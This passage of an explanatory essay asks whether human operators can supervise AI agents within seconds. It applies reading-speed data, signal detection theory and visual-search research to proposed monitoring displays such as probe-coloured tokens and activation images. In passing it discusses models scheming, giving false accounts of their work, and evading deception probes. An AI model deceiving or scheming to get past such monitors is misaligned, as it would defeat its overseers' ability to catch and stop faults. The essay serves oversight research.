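# Supervising AI systems within seconds or minutes: what human perception allows

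## The idea of supervising AI in seconds, and the terms needed to judge it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means supervising AI systems so that people can recognise failures and correct them. Recent writing on the subject deals largely with agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions with tools or other software. An agent may search a folder, edit the files it finds there, run a program and send the result, without a person approving each step. Agents act faster than people can read, and a company can run dozens or hundreds of them at once. The operator is the person who watches such a system and can intervene.

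Oversight of AI systems can be slow or fast. In slow oversight, which takes days or weeks, a team collects the records of a suspicious episode, runs controlled experiments on the model, works out how it failed, and decides whether to change its training or halt its use. In fast oversight, which takes seconds to minutes, an operator watches what a system is doing, recognises a dangerous course of action, and blocks the output or shuts the system down. Cleo Nardo, a writer on AI safety, drew this distinction in a short online comment and observed that the AI safety community had mostly concentrated on the slow kind. Nardo also proposed a way of attempting the fast kind, called "Visual Cortex in the Loop". The name combines the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what the eyes take in, with "human in the loop", the usual phrase for a person who has some say in what an automated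 system does.

### Why anyone would watch an agent while it works

A user who gives an agent a goal also leaves it some choice in how to pursue it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, calls the difference between what the user asks for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". When the two differ, the agent may alter data, delete files or misallocate resources. Because it works quickly across several connected systems, a small mistake can spread before anyone looks at the result.

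Checks before and after an AI agent's work catch only some of its errors. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), testers cannot list in advance every sequence of actions open to a flexible agent, and testing multi-step behaviour costs so much more than testing single answers that most companies using agents could not afford reliable coverage. Reviewers who see only the finished output also miss errors. The paper concludes that someone has to assess an agent's actions while the agent is carrying them out, but this argument leaves open whether a person can do so.

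The phrase "human in the loop" does not specify what the person does. They may set the goal, approve a plan, confirm a transaction, monitor a stream of activity, step in during execution, inspect the final product or investigate an incident. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, lists these roles and notes that each has its own information, delay and workload. For instance, someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in a low-level command that follows. Fast oversight concerns the people who monitor activity and step in during execution.

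Few software developers seem to monitor AI agents in real time at present. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use agents, defines real-time monitoring as observing agents at work and intervening when needed, for example by reading action logs or pausing an agent midway. The participants rarely did this, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative. The researchers suspect this was because the developers delegated small tasks that agents finished quickly, so a glance or a look at the final output seemed enough. That may well be enough for small tasks, but on longer ones developers risk missing errors that a review of the output does not reveal.

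Air traffic control is a more mature case than the software study, where developers worked from ad hoc cues. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing oversight, separates a real-time layer from systemic and compliance layers and uses a control room to illustrate the first. Controllers follow conflict alerts and predicted flight paths continuously, stay peripherally aware of unexpected weather alerts and error reports, and compare what the software shows with physical instruments and flight strips. They also train intensively in what the signals mean and how the system can fail.

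### Nardo's proposal

Nardo expects fast human oversight to be useful only in some cases, since weaker AI models that developers trust could probably make any judgement that takes a person minutes. A person may still be worth having when the stakes are high and decisions are rare enough to keep labour costs tolerable, or in domains where the weaker models are not robust enough. But when decisions are rare, the operator spends most of a shift monitoring a system with nothing wrong.

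Nardo thinks the operator cannot work by reading in either case, because people take in text too slowly. Nardo proposes presenting the activity of AI systems in a form that makes better use of vision, on the grounds that the visual cortex has higher bandwidth, processes more in parallel and is better at detecting anomalies. Reading also uses vision, so the claim is that colour, shape and movement can spare the operator from reading word by word. Nardo's comment offers no experiment to support this empirical claim about perception.

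Several of the proposed displays start from a model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes an input or produces an output. There are far too many of these for anyone to inspect directly, so researchers use probes. A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property, such as deception, from the activations. In its common linear form it has a weight *w* for each activation *a*, and its score is

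*s* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*,

where *b* is a constant. Researchers fit the weights on examples that they have labelled beforehand, say honest and deceptive answers, until the deceptive ones tend to score higher. Geometrically the weights pick out a direction in the space of all possible activations, and a high score means that the model's current activations lie far along it. In a separate comment Nardo described a very crude version: train a linear probe on words such as "hacking" and "collusion", then flag a model whenever its activations point that way during a task that gives it no reason to represent such ideas. Nardo asked whether this would catch 80 per cent of potential scheming or almost none of it, and did not claim to know.

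The proposed displays are these:

- An emoji log. Developers prompt or further train a model to mark its output with symbols for its current activity, such as a magnifying glass for searching or a warning sign for uncertainty.
- Tokens coloured by probes. A token is the unit in which a language model produces text, a word or a piece of one. Each token appears in a colour that depends on a probe's score, and hue and saturation can carry two probes at once.
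- Activations turned into images. An image generator draws what the model is representing, so that a dog appears when the model is processing the idea of a dog.
- Activations turned into video. The pictures form a continuous stream, and one stream might combine hundreds of AI systems working on the same project.
- A swarm picture. Each agent appears as a moving particle, its colour gives its state, and a network of links shows which agents are interacting.

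Unlike the rest, the emoji log is part of the model's own output. This matters for safety because a model that produces a false account of its work in words can produce the same one in emoji. A probe does not rely on the model's account, although it may be wrong for other reasons.

### How much text one person can read

The premise that reading is too slow can be checked against measured reading speeds. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute.

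If three English words make about four tokens, a person reading 238 words a minute takes in about 5.3 tokens a second. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second, the rate assumed here, writes more than nine times as fast as that person reads. A hundred such agents produce 5,000 tokens a second, about 950 times what the person can read. One minute of their output is 225,000 words, which would take the person almost 16 hours to read.

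Faster reading does not close a gap of this size. When people read, their eyes jump along the text and take in only a few letters at each brief stop, called a fixation. Brysbaert reproduces a rough estimate by the psychologist Mark Seidenberg that 240 fixations a minute, at 7 letters each, cover 1,680 letters, or 280 words at six characters per word including the space. The Center for Educational Progress' *Does reading speed matter?* puts the fastest confirmed rate with comprehension at no more than 800 words a minute, in laboratory conditions where words appear one after another at the same spot so that the eyes need not move. The reading researcher Ronald Carver estimated that people can scan a text for particular words, without reading it, at 650 words a minute.

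Older school and college tests come closer to an operator's job because students had to find something wrong. Each short passage contained a word that spoiled its sense, and the student had to mark it. Brysbaert's review gives a rate of about 309 words a minute for a test with easy passages. The rate was 212 on a test with harder passages, and on another such test it was 154 for students tested in 1928 and 130 for students tested in 1978. Miles Tinker, who studied reading for decades, objected to the harder tests because they forced readers to trade speed against accuracy. His objection is fair if the aim is to measure normal reading, but an operator looking for a faulty action faces the same trade-off.

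| Way of reading | Words per minute | Tokens per second | Output of 100 agents, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a wrong word in harder text (1978 students) | 130 | 2.9 | about 1,700 |
| Average silent reading of non-fiction | 238 | 5.3 | about 950 |
| Upper end of the usual range | 300 | 6.7 | 750 |
| Scanning for particular words | 650 | 14.4 | about 350 |
| Fastest confirmed reading in the laboratory | 800 | 17.8 | about 280 |

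The assumed output is the least certain number here. Agents often pause while a tool runs, but even if they wrote only a tenth of the time, the average reader would still face about 95 times too much text. An operator could read only about a thousandth of the output, but something other than reading would have to select it. The calculation supports Nardo's premise about text. It does not show that a picture of the same activity would work better, because the operator must also move their eyes around a picture and can overlook what is in it.

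### Hits, misses and false alarms

Deciding whether a coloured transcript helps an operator more than a plain one requires a measure of how well people detect faults, and psychologists take theirs from signal detection theory. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe the theory as applicable to any area of psychology in which people have to tell two types of stimuli apart. New York University's *Signal Detection Theory*, a lecture, introduces it through a radiologist who searches a scan for a tumour. The tumour is there or it is not, and the radiologist says yes or no, which makes four possible outcomes. For an operator they look like this:

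| | Operator reports a fault | Operator reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| An agent is deleting the wrong files | Hit: the operator can stop it | Miss: the deletion goes on |
| The agent is working correctly | False alarm: the operator interrupts good work | Correct rejection: the work goes on |

The hit rate, *H*, is the share of real faults that the operator reports. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of harmless cases in which the operator reports a fault. A hit rate means little by itself, since an operator who reports a fault in every case will have a hit rate of 100 per cent.

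The theory assumes that each case gives the observer some amount of evidence of a fault, and that this amount varies even among harmless cases. The amounts for harmless cases form one bell curve, and those for faulty cases form a second that is centred higher and overlaps the first. Appalachian State University's *Theory of Signal Detectability* describes a decision rule in which the observer sets a criterion, or threshold amount of evidence, and says yes to any case above it. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the observer is guessing.

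Nobody can see these curves, but the hit and false-alarm rates are enough to recover d′. Place the centre of the harmless curve at 0, the centre of the faulty curve at d′ and the criterion at *k*. Let z(*p*) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the area below it. The false-alarm rate is the area of the harmless curve above *k*, so *k* = −z(*F*). The hit rate is the area of the faulty curve above *k*, so d′ − *k* = z(*H*). Putting the first result into the second gives

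d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Claremont Graduate University's *Signal Detection* tutorial gives an example with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30. Since z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.30) is −0.524, d′ = 1.282 + 0.524, or about 1.81. (The tutorial uses the opposite sign for z, so it subtracts in the opposite order and gets the same result.) An example from McMaster University has a lower hit rate, 0.75, but also a lower false-alarm rate, 0.10. The z values are 0.674 and −1.282, so d′ is slightly higher, at about 1.96.

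If these were two operators, the one who caught fewer faults would be slightly better at telling faults from normal work, but they would differ more in their criterion. The first says yes to anything more than 0.52 standard deviations above the average harmless case, and the second says yes only above 1.28. Perlman's *|STAT Data Manipulation and Analysis* describes a common measure of this bias, β, which is the height of the faulty curve at the criterion divided by the height of the harmless one. A value of 1 is neutral, lower values indicate a bias toward yes, and higher values indicate a bias toward no. The first operator's β is about 0.5 and the second's is about 1.8.

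The practical difference is large when faults are rare. Suppose each operator judges 1,000 actions, 10 of which are faulty. The first catches 9 faults and raises 297 false alarms. The second catches 7 or 8 and raises 99. The theory can't be used alone to decide which is preferable, because that depends on the harm done by missing a fault and the harm done by stopping good work. As the University of Birmingham's *Signal Detection Theory* course notes explain, the theory is useful because it separates an observer's ability to discriminate from such value judgements. A display that raises d′ lets the operator catch more faults at the same rate of false alarms. A display that raises hits and false alarms together but leaves d′ unchanged has only made the operator more willing to call an action faulty.

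The formula does not include time. Under the usual scoring, an operator who notices the wrong deletion after the last file is gone still scores a hit, so a test of fast oversight has to set a deadline and count later reports as misses.

### From a signal to an intervention

An operator's d′ covers only part of what is needed to stop the agent that is deleting the wrong files. First, there must be a signal, meaning some difference from normal work in the agent's actions, messages or activations, and a probe or log must detect it. The display must then make the signal visible, and a slight change of tint may not be enough. The operator must search for the mark among many others and find it, which requires sustained attention, perhaps through hours in which nothing happened. The operator must then decide whether the mark indicates a fault or a harmless oddity. Finally, the operator needs a working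 control, and the action must take effect before the damage is done.

If any of these links fails, supervision fails, however well the others work. An excellent probe is useless to an operator who is looking at another part of the screen, and a prompt, correct decision is useless if the stop command reaches the agent too late. Moderate weaknesses also compound. If each of the six links worked nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the operator would stop the agent in time in only 53 per cent of cases. Delays add up too, so a minute of hesitation cancels the time saved by a fast display.

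Tests of oversight should therefore follow a fault through to its outcome. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring detection, the quality of the intervention, the time it takes, the mental load on the operator and how well the system recovers. An approval button alone is not evidence that oversight does well on any of these measures. The survey also requires that the operator have meaningful alternatives. An operator who can only let a hundred agents continue or stop them all has a strong reason to wait for more evidence, and in fast oversight waiting may do as much harm as missing the fault.

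## What people see at once and what they must search for

An operator with 200 agents on one screen has to find the faulty one before judging it. Psychologists study this kind of task with the visual search experiment, in which a person looks for a target among other items, called distractors. A display appears, and the person presses one key if the target is there and another if it is not. The experimenter varies the number of items, or set size, and records how long each answer takes. The average times often fall close to a straight line:

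RT = *a* + *b* × set size.

RT is the response time. The intercept, *a*, is the time for steps that don't depend on the number of items, such as choosing a key and moving a finger. The slope, *b*, is the extra time for each added item. With an intercept of 400 milliseconds and a slope of 30 milliseconds per item, a person needs 700 milliseconds for ten items and 1,300 for thirty. When the slope is close to zero, adding items barely slows the search, and psychologists say that the target pops out.

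### Single features and combinations

*A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) offers an explanation of why some targets pop out and others do not. In this theory, the visual system registers simple features such as colour, orientation and direction of movement automatically, over the whole visual field at once. It registers each kind of feature separately, so it can detect red without registering which shape is red. Attention then moves from one location to another and joins the features at each into an object. Where attention has not yet gone, features can join up wrongly. Someone who glances at a red X and a green T may therefore report a red T, an error that Treisman and Gelade called an illusory conjunction.

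The theory predicts that one red item among green ones will pop out, because any red in the record of colours reveals the target. A red vertical line among red horizontal lines and green vertical ones should not pop out, because every other line is also red or vertical. The observer has to attend to each line to learn whether it is both. A target defined by a combination of features, like this one, is called a conjunction.

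In their first experiment, six people searched cards that held 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters. The distractors were always green Xs and brown Ts. In one condition the target was a green T, which shares its colour with the Xs and its shape with the Ts. In the other it was either a blue letter or an S, so a single feature was enough to identify it. Each extra letter added 28.7 milliseconds to the time needed to find the green T, but only 3.1 milliseconds for the blue letter or the S. When there was no green T, each extra letter added 67.1 milliseconds. An increase to roughly double would be expected if people checked letters one by one, because someone who finds the target can stop about halfway through on average.

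Two of the participants continued practising for 13 blocks, 1,664 trials in all, and their search times for the green T still rose in a straight line with the number of letters. Treisman and Gelade allowed that longer or different training might succeed, but a designer who marks faulty agents with a combination of colour and shape cannot count on operators learning to spot them at a glance.

Letters are a problem for the same reason. Different letters can be made of the same strokes, arranged differently. A T and an L each consist of one horizontal and one vertical line, so no single stroke distinguishes a T from an L.

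### Guided Search

During the 1980s, other researchers found that people often search for conjunctions faster than the theory predicted. Jeremy Wolfe developed a model called Guided Search to explain this. *Guided Search 6.0* (Wolfe, 2021), the current version, gives the example of searching for a 2 among 5s, drawn as on a digital clock. The two digits have the same strokes, so people have to inspect them. But if people know that the 2 is purple, and if only half of the digits are purple, they can ignore the others, and the slope falls by half.

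In Wolfe's model, the visual system combines several kinds of information into a priority map, a constantly updated estimate of where attention should go next. A location gets higher priority if the item there differs from its neighbours or has features the person is looking for. Earlier searches, rewards and the layout of a familiar scene also affect priority. Attention selects the location with the highest priority, then the next, about 20 times a second. Recognising an object takes longer, at least 150 milliseconds, so the visual system must be processing several objects at once. Wolfe compares this to a car wash, where cars enter one at a time but several are inside together.

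When the target is absent, a person stops searching once an internal signal to give up reaches a threshold. The threshold falls each time the person correctly reports that there is no target, and rises after a miss. When faults are rare, correct reports of no target are frequent, so the threshold falls and people stop searching too soon, which makes them miss more of the faults that do occur.

In this model, pop-out and item-by-item search are the two ends of a continuum, which fits the range of slopes in the table. Wolfe estimated the figures in the last row from the speed of eye movements, and the other figures are measurements.

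| Search | Target present (ms per item) | Target absent (ms per item) |
|---|---|---|
| An odd item with a unique basic feature (Wolfe) | about 1 | about 1 |
| A blue letter or an S among green Xs and brown Ts (Treisman and Gelade) | 3.1 | 25.1 |
| A red O among green Os and red Ns (Treisman and Gelade) | 20.5 | 39.5 |
| A green T among green Xs and brown Ts (Treisman and Gelade) | 28.7 | 67.1 |
| A digital 2 among 5s (Wolfe) | 43 | 95 |
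| A green T among green Xs and Ts of a similar blue (Treisman and Gelade) | 55.1 | 92.4 |
| The triplet TLT among other triplets of Ts and Ls (Wolfe) | about 150 | about 300 |

Slopes reflect more than guidance. *Distractor Dwelling, Skipping, and Revisiting Determine Target Absent Performance* presents evidence that search time depends on how long people spend on each distractor as well as how many they inspect. A designer can therefore speed up a search by making normal items easier to dismiss, even if nothing directs the operator towards the faulty one.

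### Which differences guide attention

Wolfe and Horowitz (2017) reviewed the evidence for each attribute that might guide attention and estimated that only about two dozen do. Colour, motion, orientation and size undoubtedly guide attention, and flicker, curvature and some aspects of shape probably do. Wolfe and Horowitz doubt that the identity of a letter does, and they think semantic category, threat and a change of colour probably do not. When people look for the highest number in a display, the appearance of the digits guides their attention, not the value. So if each agent's tile showed a deception score as a numeral, a 97 among lower scores would not stand out for being high.

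Even a guiding attribute attracts attention only if the difference is large enough. People can see that a line is half a degree off vertical when they attend to it, but according to Wolfe, a tilted line must differ from its neighbours by roughly 10 to 15 degrees to attract attention. Colour differences must also be larger to attract attention than to be seen. *Do you know what you’re looking for?* explains that a coarse representation of the target guides attention during search, so asking operators to look for one precise shade of orange gives them little help in a display full of other shades of orange.

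Wolfe credits John Duncan and Glyn Humphreys with two rules, published in 1989. Search becomes easier as the target differs more from the distractors, and as the distractors differ less from one another. Treisman and Gelade's second experiment illustrates the first rule. Each extra item added an average of 20.5 milliseconds to the search for a conjunction when the colours and shapes were easy to tell apart, and 55.1 milliseconds when they were similar. Participants also missed more targets when the letters were similar, up to 20.7 per cent in displays of 36 items. The experimenters excluded two other participants because they missed so many targets in the large displays.

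How much an item stands out depends on the colours around it. In a demonstration by Wolfe and Horowitz, two items are the same shade of purple. One pops out because the items around it have very different colours, while the other is inconspicuous because the colours around it are close to purple, although no other item nearby has exactly its shade. A difference in colour is also easier to notice when the contrasting items are close together. An orange target is harder to find among a mixture of red and yellow items than among items that are all red or all yellow, which is a reason not to use orange as a warning if red and yellow both mean normal work.

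People also find an item with an added feature more easily than one with a missing feature. *Gaze in Visual Search Is Guided More Efficiently by Positive Cues* gives the example of a Q, which has an extra stroke and is easier to find among Os than an O is among Qs. By the same reasoning, operators should find a warning light that has come on more easily than an activity light that has gone out.

### Two hundred agents on a screen

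Suppose an operator is watching 200 tiles, one for each agent, and one agent is faulty. Suppose also that everything other than search takes 400 milliseconds, close to what Treisman and Gelade measured for conjunctions. If the faulty tile has a unique colour and each tile adds 1 millisecond, the operator finds it in 400 + 200 × 1 = 600 milliseconds. If a combination of features marks it and each tile adds 25 milliseconds, finding it takes an average of 400 + 200 × 25 = 5,400 milliseconds, or 5.4 seconds.

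| Mark on the faulty tile | Slope (ms per tile) | Average time to find it | Time to conclude that there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unique colour | 1 | 0.6 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| A combination of features | 25 | 5.4 seconds | 10.4 seconds |
| Small letters that the operator must look at directly | 150 | 30.4 seconds | 60.4 seconds |

The last column assumes that the slope doubles when there is no target, except for a unique colour. It may be the more important column, because on most checks of the screen there will be nothing to find. An operator who takes ten seconds to confirm that nothing is wrong can check at most six times a minute. When there is a fault, the combined mark takes 4.8 seconds longer to find, and in that time an agent writing 50 tokens a second produces another 240 tokens, enough for several commands.

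Colour can also shorten the search by narrowing the candidates. If 20 of the 200 tiles are orange and the operator knows that the fault is among them, a search at 25 milliseconds per candidate takes 0.9 seconds instead of 5.4. An imperfect probe can therefore be useful if it rarely leaves the faulty agent out of the orange group.

These times are extrapolations, because Treisman and Gelade never showed more than 36 items. Their participants also knew what to look for and expected it on half of the trials. They missed 8.2 per cent of the green Ts in displays of 30 letters, compared with 3.8 per cent in smaller displays. With 200 tiles, one should expect more misses as well as longer searches.

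### What the eyes take in at each stop

The calculation ignores where the operator is looking. People see sharply only in a small area around the point of gaze. Outside it, they have trouble recognising an item with others close beside it, an effect called crowding. This is why readers have to look at one word after another, and why the triplets of Ts and Ls in the table take so long. Each triplet needs its own fixation, and the eyes make only three or four a second. Colour is less affected, and in one of Wolfe's displays a red spot can draw attention from much further out than an oval shape can.

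Johan Hulleman and Christian Olivers proposed a rival account based on eye movements. They argue that people search by region rather than item by item. At each fixation, a person takes in a region called the functional visual field, judges from its overall statistics whether it contains the target, and moves on if it does not. The region is smaller when the target is harder to distinguish from the other items. According to *Medium versus difficult visual search*, a large field produces the flat slopes of Treisman and Gelade's feature searches, and a smaller one produces the results that Wolfe attributes to guidance. In Hulleman and Olivers' simulations, a single fixation covered up to 30 items in an easy search, 7 in one of medium difficulty and 1 in a difficult one.

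Fixations during search last 180 to 275 milliseconds on average, according to *Eye movements when viewing advertisements*. If each fixation lasts 250 milliseconds, scanning 200 tiles takes about 2 seconds (7 fixations) when each fixation covers 30 tiles, about 7 seconds (29 fixations) when each covers 7, and 50 seconds when each covers one. These times are fairly close to those in the table of tiles, although the assumptions are quite different. The disagreement goes back at least to Pashler (1987), who proposed that people search clump by clump and process the items within each clump together.

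Wolfe accepts that eye movements constrain search, but he still thinks that attention selects individual items within each fixation, and he doubts that behavioural data can easily separate the two accounts. When people in his laboratory searched for a T among Ls, they could detect the target within about 5 to 8 degrees of where they were looking, or roughly 5 to 8 centimetres on a monitor 60 centimetres away. Yet even when the T was within 2 degrees, they looked at it within their next three fixations only about 70 per cent of the time. A record of where an operator looked is therefore weak evidence that the operator saw what was there.

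### Seeing the whole display

People also perceive some properties of a group without examining its members, an ability psychologists call ensemble perception. Dan Ariely showed observers up to 16 circles of different sizes for half a second, then a single circle, and asked whether it was larger or smaller than the group's average. *Value associations bias ensemble perception* recounts that they estimated the average to within about 4 per cent but could not identify which individual sizes had been present. *Comparing explicit and implicit ensemble perception* lists orientation, brightness, colour, position and facial expression among the other features that people can average quickly, and adds that they also perceive how much a group varies.

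Data graphics depend on this ability. In a 2016 review, Danielle Szafir and colleagues divided the tasks that ensemble coding supports in data visualisation into identifying a set of values, summarising it, separating one group from another, and estimating structure such as a trend. Someone watching a field of coloured tiles could do all four. But perceived averages are not always accurate. *Visualization as a stimulus domain for vision science* notes that when people estimate the average of a set of bars, the bars' total length or area influences the estimate, and that nobody has explained why.

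Ensemble perception helps operators notice faults that many agents share. If all 200 agents drifted towards a suspicious state together, no tile would stand out from its neighbours, but the average colour of the screen would shift. The average is almost useless for finding a single faulty agent. If the agents were shown as 200 circles of equal size and one grew to five times that size, the average size would rise by only 2 per cent, which is less than the error in Ariely's experiment. The operator would notice that circle because its size makes it pop out, but the average would not reveal a difference too subtle to pop out.

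*Global and local interference effects in ensemble encoding* points out that people usually think they see every member of a group in good detail, although they retain little about any one of them. An operator may therefore feel sure of having seen all 200 tiles after seeing only their general colour.

### Pictures seen for a fraction of a second

Nardo's proposal to turn activations into pictures or video depends on how quickly people can extract meaning from images. Mary Potter tested this by showing people rapid streams of pictures, each replacing the last. *Opinion on the event-related potential signature of automatic detection of violated regularity* summarises her early result that, when each picture lasted 113 milliseconds, people could detect a scene described to them beforehand more often than chance. In 2014 Potter and colleagues reported better-than-chance detection at 13 milliseconds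 per picture, even when people were told what to look for only after the stream had ended.

That result is disputed. A picture's trace in the visual system can outlast the picture unless the next one interferes with it, so the brain may process a picture shown for 13 milliseconds for far longer than that. John Maguire and Piers Howe argued in 2016 that Potter's pictures interfered with one another too weakly. When they used stronger masks, people failed to detect the meaning of pictures shown for 27 milliseconds.

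The outcome matters less to an operator than the task itself. *Mechanisms of human dynamic object recognition revealed by sequential deep neural networks* describes a typical version, in which 36 people each read the name of a category, such as flowers, and then saw six photographs for between 13 and 160 milliseconds each. They answered whether the category had appeared, and if it had, they tried to pick the right picture out of two. They had one question, known in advance, about a stream that lasted less than a second, whereas an operator often does not know what form trouble will take and has to watch for hours. The method is also not especially fast for large groups. Showing one picture from each of 200 agents, at 80 milliseconds per picture, takes 16 seconds, and an operator could search a static screen of tiles in that time.

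Radiologists' work is closer to the operator's because the abnormalities they look for vary and are often subtle. In *Finding cancer in mammograms*, Karla Evans and colleagues showed mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, to radiologists and untrained people. The radiologists achieved a d′ of about 0.7 when they saw an image for a quarter of a second and up to about 1 when they saw it for two seconds. The untrained people did no better than chance. After seeing an image for half a second, the radiologists could tell better than chance that something was wrong, but when asked to mark the abnormality on a blank outline, they were no more accurate than if they had guessed.

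A d′ of 0.7 is a small advantage. With a neutral criterion, an observer at that level catches 64 per cent of the abnormal images and raises a false alarm on 36 per cent of the normal ones. If an operator judged 1,000 glimpses of an agent display equally well, and 10 of them contained a fault, the operator would catch about 6 and raise about 356 false alarms. An operator might use such impressions to choose which screens to examine more closely, but they could not justify stopping an agent.

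Later studies support the idea that this first impression exists, but also show how weak it is. In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer* (2018), Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues tested 23 radiologists and found that they could detect an abnormality even in earlier mammograms from women who later developed cancer, taken before there was any overt sign. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (2021), Raat, Farr and colleagues compared half a second of viewing with unlimited viewing and found no consistent difference in performance, so more time does not seem to strengthen this signal.

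Researchers disagree about where the signal comes from. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence* distinguishes impressions that come from one spot, and can lead the eyes to it, from those that come from the texture of the whole breast. In *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, Raat and Evans (2023) had 34 radiologists judge images with the coarse detail filtered out. Two of the four filters improved their judgement of mammograms taken years before a cancer appeared. If fine texture carries the signal, shrinking a display to fit more agents on the screen could destroy information that an expert had learned to use.

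The untrained participants' failure is the most important result for oversight. Radiologists have seen images of thousands of normal breasts, and later tests reveal which of their patients had cancer. Nobody has comparable experience with pictures of a model's activations. An operator might gain it if the pictures stayed consistent and reliable feedback followed each judgement, but changing the model or how its activations are drawn could make that experience worthless.

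### Does vision have more bandwidth than reading?

Nardo argues for visual displays partly because the visual cortex has higher bandwidth. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a survey by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, seems to count against this. It estimates that people's senses gather about a billion bits a second, but that human behaviour proceeds at only about 10. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the lower figure measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person can remove each second. In typing, the choice of key counts because it changes the text, but the force of the keystroke and a blink between two letters do not count.

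Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in a reply published in 2025 that the brain works at a higher rate than this. They argued that the estimate draws on too narrow a set of tasks and leaves out the largely unconscious control of posture and movement. This is a reasonable objection to a claim about the whole brain, but it hardly affects the operator, because controlling posture takes a lot of computation that doesn't help identify a faulty agent.

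At 238 words a minute and six characters per word, a reader covers about 24 characters a second. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per character, so the reader takes in about 24 bits a second. That is the same order of magnitude as the other tasks in Zheng and Meister's survey, so reading does not fall below the limit, and pictures are unlikely to let people make judgements far faster.

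But an operator does not need to make judgements at a high rate. Picking one faulty agent out of 200 equally likely candidates takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, which a person working at 10 bits a second can do in under a second. That is close to the 0.6 seconds calculated for a tile with a unique colour. Judging every tile separately, with fault and no fault equally likely, would take 200 bits and 20 seconds. Vision can discard most of a display before the slow part of the process begins. Text allows much less of this, because readers have to look at the words to discard them. So Nardo is right about bandwidth in the sense of how much the visual system can sift, but not in the sense of how many things a person can judge.

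### What detecting an anomaly requires

Nardo also claims that vision is better at detecting anomalies. This is well supported in one respect, because people can find an odd item almost instantly without knowing beforehand what will be odd about it. Telling someone to look for "anything unusual" in a transcript does not produce this effect. But the effect occurs only if the normal items look alike, or at least vary in a way the operator has learned, and the anomaly differs widely from them in an attribute that guides attention.

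Pictures of what each model is representing would often fail both conditions. If 199 agents produce pictures of spreadsheets, streets, faces and maps, a dog from the 200th is just one more different picture. Wolfe reports that when people look for a particular object among varied objects, each added object slows them about as much as in a search for a 2 among 5s. At 43 milliseconds per picture, finding the dog among 200 would take about 9 seconds, even for an operator who knew to look for a dog. Categories can help somewhat. In one experiment, people searching for animals ignored coins and flags, which are too round or too rectangular, but inspected crumpled clothes. A rough resemblance in shape guided them, so an operator would not check the picture of a dangerous idea any sooner if it looked like the others.

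Emoji have a similar weakness. A yellow warning sign could pop out among grey magnifying glasses, but only because of its colour, and it would be much harder to find among yellow faces and folders. Tokens coloured by a probe come closest to meeting the conditions. If nearly all of the text is grey and a high score turns a word bright red, the operator should find that word at once. But a slightly redder word will not stand out when every token has its own shade on a continuous scale, because the normal text is already a mixture of colours. Using the colours to show two probes at once would make the word even harder to spot.

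A display can meet both conditions only for differences that someone has chosen to show. If an agent deletes the wrong files because of an honest misunderstanding, a deception probe would detect nothing, and the agent's tile would stay the same colour as the others.

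## Displays that keep changing

An operator who watches many agents has to divide their gaze among them, because they can look directly at only one small area of the screen at a time. Meanwhile, one agent's tile may turn red and another go back to grey. If a fault appears just after the operator looks away, they will not see it until they look back, and a brief fault may be over by then.

### How often a signal needs a look

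In the 1960s, the psychologist John Senders worked out a rule for monitoring changing displays. People in his experiments watched a bank of dials whose pointers moved unpredictably, and pressed a switch whenever a pointer crossed a limit. Senders borrowed the sampling theorem from communications engineering (Eisma, Hancock and de Winter, 2020, *On Senders's Models of Visual Sampling Behavior*). The theorem gives the number of readings a second needed to reconstruct a changing signal.

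A signal of this kind is a sum of regular waves, some slow and some fast. The frequency of the fastest is the signal's bandwidth, *W*, in cycles per second, or hertz (Hz). Suppose someone reads the signal *f* times a second, so that reading number *n* comes at time *n*/*f*. A wave of frequency *W* and a wave of frequency *f* − *W* then give identical readings, because

cos(2π(*f* − *W*)*n*/*f*) = cos(2π*n* − 2π*Wn*/*f*) = cos(2π*Wn*/*f*).

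The reader can tell which wave is present only if the signal cannot contain the second one, so *f* − *W* must be greater than *W*. This means that *f* must be greater than 2*W*, and by the theorem any such rate is enough. If each look lasts *D* seconds, the signal takes up a share 2*WD* of the reader's time, and the shares of all the signals cannot add up to more than 1. A dial with a bandwidth of 0.48 Hz, read in looks of 0.3 seconds, takes up 29 per cent.

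Senders first tested the rule on five students, who watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days. They looked at each dial 2.44*W* + 0.05 times a second, slightly more often than the rule requires. Five other students later watched six dials and looked at each one 0.61*W* + 0.18 times a second. They looked at the fastest dial about half as often as the rule requires and at the slowest about three times as often.

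The bandwidths add up to 1.20 Hz in both experiments, so Senders's formula gives the same load for four dials as for six, 72 per cent of the person's time at 0.3 seconds a look. The six-dial students had practised less, which may explain part of the difference. But extra dials may also add work that the formula leaves out. Senders suspected that people forget the state of the slow dials, and an operator with dozens of agents has far more states to remember.

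### What draws the next look

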